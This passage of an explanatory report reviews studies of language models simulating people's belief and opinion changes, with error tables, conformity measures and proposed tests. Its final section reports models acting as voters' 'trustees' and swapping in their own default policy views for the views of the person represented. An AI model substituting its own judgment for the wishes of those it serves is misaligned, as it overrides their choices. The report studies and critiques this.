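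Six models then predicted all of the second ratings. Each prompt contained the participant's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic data, answers to a short personality test, and the comments that person had read.

| Model | Average of people's ratings minus the model's | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
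| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

After a correction for testing six models, only Llama's average rating differed significantly from people's. GPT-5-Mini had the second-largest individual errors, but its average was closest to people's because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Errors on one topic also partly offset errors on another, so the averages hide some differences.

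These figures don't show whether the models can predict who changes their rating, because the comparison lacks a no-change baseline. The models were given people's first ratings, and a baseline that repeated those ratings would have an average error equal to the average size of people's changes. If people moved by 0.7 points on average, for example, the baseline would have a lower average error than four of the six models. It would be a strong baseline, because people kept their first rating more often than the models predicted.

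The models predicted changes too often, and the changes they predicted were too small, often a single point. People who changed their ratings tended to move further. Most of the models also gave too many neutral ratings and too few strong ones. If a one-point change is enough to make someone choose differently, the simulations will predict too many switches, but if it takes two or three points, they may predict too few.

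The models were no better than chance at predicting which comments a person would find convincing. Participants ranked the three comments they had read, and the average correlation between a model's ranking and the person's was between −0.04 and 0.02. People often disagreed about which comment was best, while each model tended to favor the same comments regardless of whom it was simulating. This suggests that the models' rankings reflect the base model's standard for a good argument. A twin with this fault might predict that Dana will trust a careful summary of the evidence when one customer's story would persuade her instead.

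Wording also affected some models more than people. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form. After reading the comments, the participants simulated by Gemini lowered their support for a universal basic income by 0.54 points when the statement favored it, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. Real participants lowered theirs by similar amounts in both cases, 0.43 and 0.36. A tester can check for this wording effect by running each decision in both forms.

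### The importance of the starting belief

Pohl and colleagues had the models infer the first ratings from the other personal data. The models inferred too few strong opinions, and all six models then gave biased second ratings.

In contrast, removing the demographic and personality data while keeping the first ratings made no consistent difference in the three models tested, and people's changes were largely unrelated to those traits. A developer who wants to predict Dana's response to the briefing should therefore ask her how likely she thinks the store brand is to work before giving her another personality test.

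In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) replicated an experiment in which people rated how true a statement was from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own ratings. Twelve openly available models simulated each person from demographic data and personality scores, and always had to infer the person's starting belief. The comparison covers 341 people and 1,023 rounds on immigration and on oil and fuel.

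The models predicted people's first ratings poorly, with a best correlation of 0.31. Models that reason before answering gave an average rating of 1.45, compared with 2.25 for people. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at recognizing the false ones. If so, some simulated people began the experiment knowing things that the real people didn't, like the twin that buys the store brand before reading the briefing.

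The models also changed their ratings more than people did, and their changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they simulated. This is harder to interpret than in the other study, because each model revised a first rating it had generated itself. If Dana starts at 3 and her simulation starts at 0, then when they see that others answered 3, Dana already matches them while her simulation is 3 points away. Her simulation may predict a large change just because its first answer was wrong.

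To measure conformity, the researchers calculated how far each person's first rating was from the average of the other ratings they saw, and correlated this gap with the change in the person's rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for 8 of them, and reached 0.55 for one small model.

Part of such a correlation can arise without any influence. Suppose a participant accidentally ticks 1 when she means 2. Her rating is now further below the others' ratings, and it will probably move up next time even if she ignores them. To account for this, a tester could calculate the same correlation using ratings the participant never saw, and treat only the excess over that figure as evidence of influence.

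In both studies, the simulations changed their answers too readily, but neither study isolates the effect of learning a missing fact. The Reddit comments mix facts with arguments, and in the study by Proma and colleagues a participant could move towards the others just to fit in. Neither study used twins with as much personal data as those in Twin-2K-500.

### Considering the other side

Developers train language models to follow instructions, so twins might abandon their attitudes too easily when a survey asks them to consider the other side. Peng and colleagues tested this in one of their 19 studies, with 1,001 people and their twins. Everyone rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, wrote an argument they found compelling for the opposing view, and rated their support again.

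The twins responded less than the people did, moving an average of 2.80 points towards the opposing view compared with 6.17. The standard deviation was 14.80 for people and 2.43 for twins, so people's reactions varied widely while most twins moved by only a few points. Twins whose predicted changes are all small and similar can't identify the few people who change their minds completely.

The difference between the averages is less certain, partly because the instructions differed for technical reasons. People had to argue specifically that a basic income was a good or a bad idea, while twins had to argue for "a different position from yours". Also, no group rated its support twice without writing an argument, so some of the change in people's ratings may be ordinary inconsistency, especially since the researchers counted any change by a person with a neutral first rating as movement towards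 the other side.

People changed their ratings slightly less when their first ratings were more extreme, but twins changed theirs slightly more. Peng and colleagues suggest that the twins may not reflect how certain people are of their attitudes. On a measure of similarity in language, a person's argument scored only slightly higher against their own twin's (0.19) than against a random twin's (0.18).

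In a second task, participants read one of two versions of an imagined situation, such as working on a team project with or without a teammate who misses a deadline. Across three situations, the version meant to provoke a reaction shifted people's ratings by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale and their twins' ratings by 0.43. But when the situation was lying in bed in pain, replacing a headache with a sharp pain in the foot shifted the twins' ratings by 0.57 points and people's by only 0.12.

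These results seem to contradict the two studies in which models changed too readily. But the tasks differed, since some involved reading other people's arguments and others involved writing one's own. The scales also differed. One step on a five-point scale is a quarter of its range, so a change of 2.80 points out of 100 would usually not show up on it. A developer therefore can't correct twins by making them all change their answers more readily or all less readily, and has to measure the error for the particular kind of information and question.

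### Long-term interests and the model's own views

In an experiment published in October 2025, Fulay and colleagues showed how a model's own views can replace those of the person it represents. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 invented American voters, and four models represented these voters in votes on ten contested policies and five on which experts largely agree. The models acted both as delegates, predicting how each voter would vote, and as trustees, scoring how well off the voter would be if the policy passed or failed.

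In one version, the models gave separate scores for six five-year periods. The total for each option was

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \delta^{t} u_t$$

where *u<sub>t</sub>* is the voter's well-being in period *t* and *δ* is the weight on the future. With *δ* close to 1, well-being in 25 years counts almost as much as well-being now. With *δ* at 0, only the first five years count. In another version, the models gave one short-term and one long-term score, and the researchers varied the weight on each.

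The researchers found each model's default view by asking it whether each policy would benefit society, without mentioning a voter. On the contested policies, the trustees' votes were closer to these defaults than the delegates' were.

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's default | Trustee votes that match it, with most weight on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
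| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Most of the shift came from voters whose predicted opinions differed most from the defaults. On contested policies, the share of votes that matched the default rose from 19 to 62 percent for Republicans but fell from 92 to 86 percent for Democrats. It rose from 54 to 76 percent for voters earning under 50,000 dollars and from 73 to 78 percent for those earning over 100,000.

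On the policies with an expert consensus, the trustees generally moved towards the experts. For example, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. This shift doesn't by itself show a benefit of better information, because the models' default opinions matched the expert view in 39 of 40 combinations of model and wording. A model would have moved in the same direction whether it used relevant evidence to work out the voter's interests or just substituted its own opinion.

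The contested policies help to separate these explanations, because no agreed fact would bring everyone to the model's position, but they don't prove that the whole shift is bias. In one example, GPT-4o voted on behalf of Margaret, a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, it opposed a government pension for everyone over 65, citing her belief in self-reliance, but as a trustee it supported the pension because she needs the money. The trustee's reasoning draws on facts about her life but leaves out her belief in self-reliance, which she might keep however well she understood her finances.

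A person's long-term interest is therefore different from her informed choice. A smoker who understands the risks and keeps smoking because he enjoys it has made an informed choice that may be bad for him in the long term. Informing Margaret would mean telling her specific facts, such as how much the pension would pay her and what it would cost in taxes, and letting her decide how much self-reliance matters. The trustee prompts don't specify any fact the voter lacks, and they have the model weigh her interests.

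A model's scores can also contain errors unrelated to facts or interests. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted for higher tariffs 97 percent of the time and for low tariffs 100 percent of the time. It contradicted itself in the same way on genetically modified food. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this smaller model isn't capable enough to give reliable scores. Other results were more robust. Averaged over the four models, trustees were more favorable to immigration than delegates were, whether the proposal was to increase it or reduce it.

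Since the voters are invented, nobody can check how they would vote after learning more. With real people, a tester could give 100 opponents of water fluoridation a factual briefing and compare their votes with a twin's predictions. If 15 change their vote but the twin predicted that 60 would, at least 45 of the predicted switches are wrong. The base model's tendency to favor fluoridation is a plausible cause.

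The tester should also include facts that push people away from the base model's usual answer. If the model generally favors cheaper medicines, for example, the tester could tell people and their twins that US regulators found a generic antidepressant less effective than the branded version. If twins switch to the branded product when the people they model do, but stay with the generic when those people still prefer to save money, the base model's default cannot explain both predictions.
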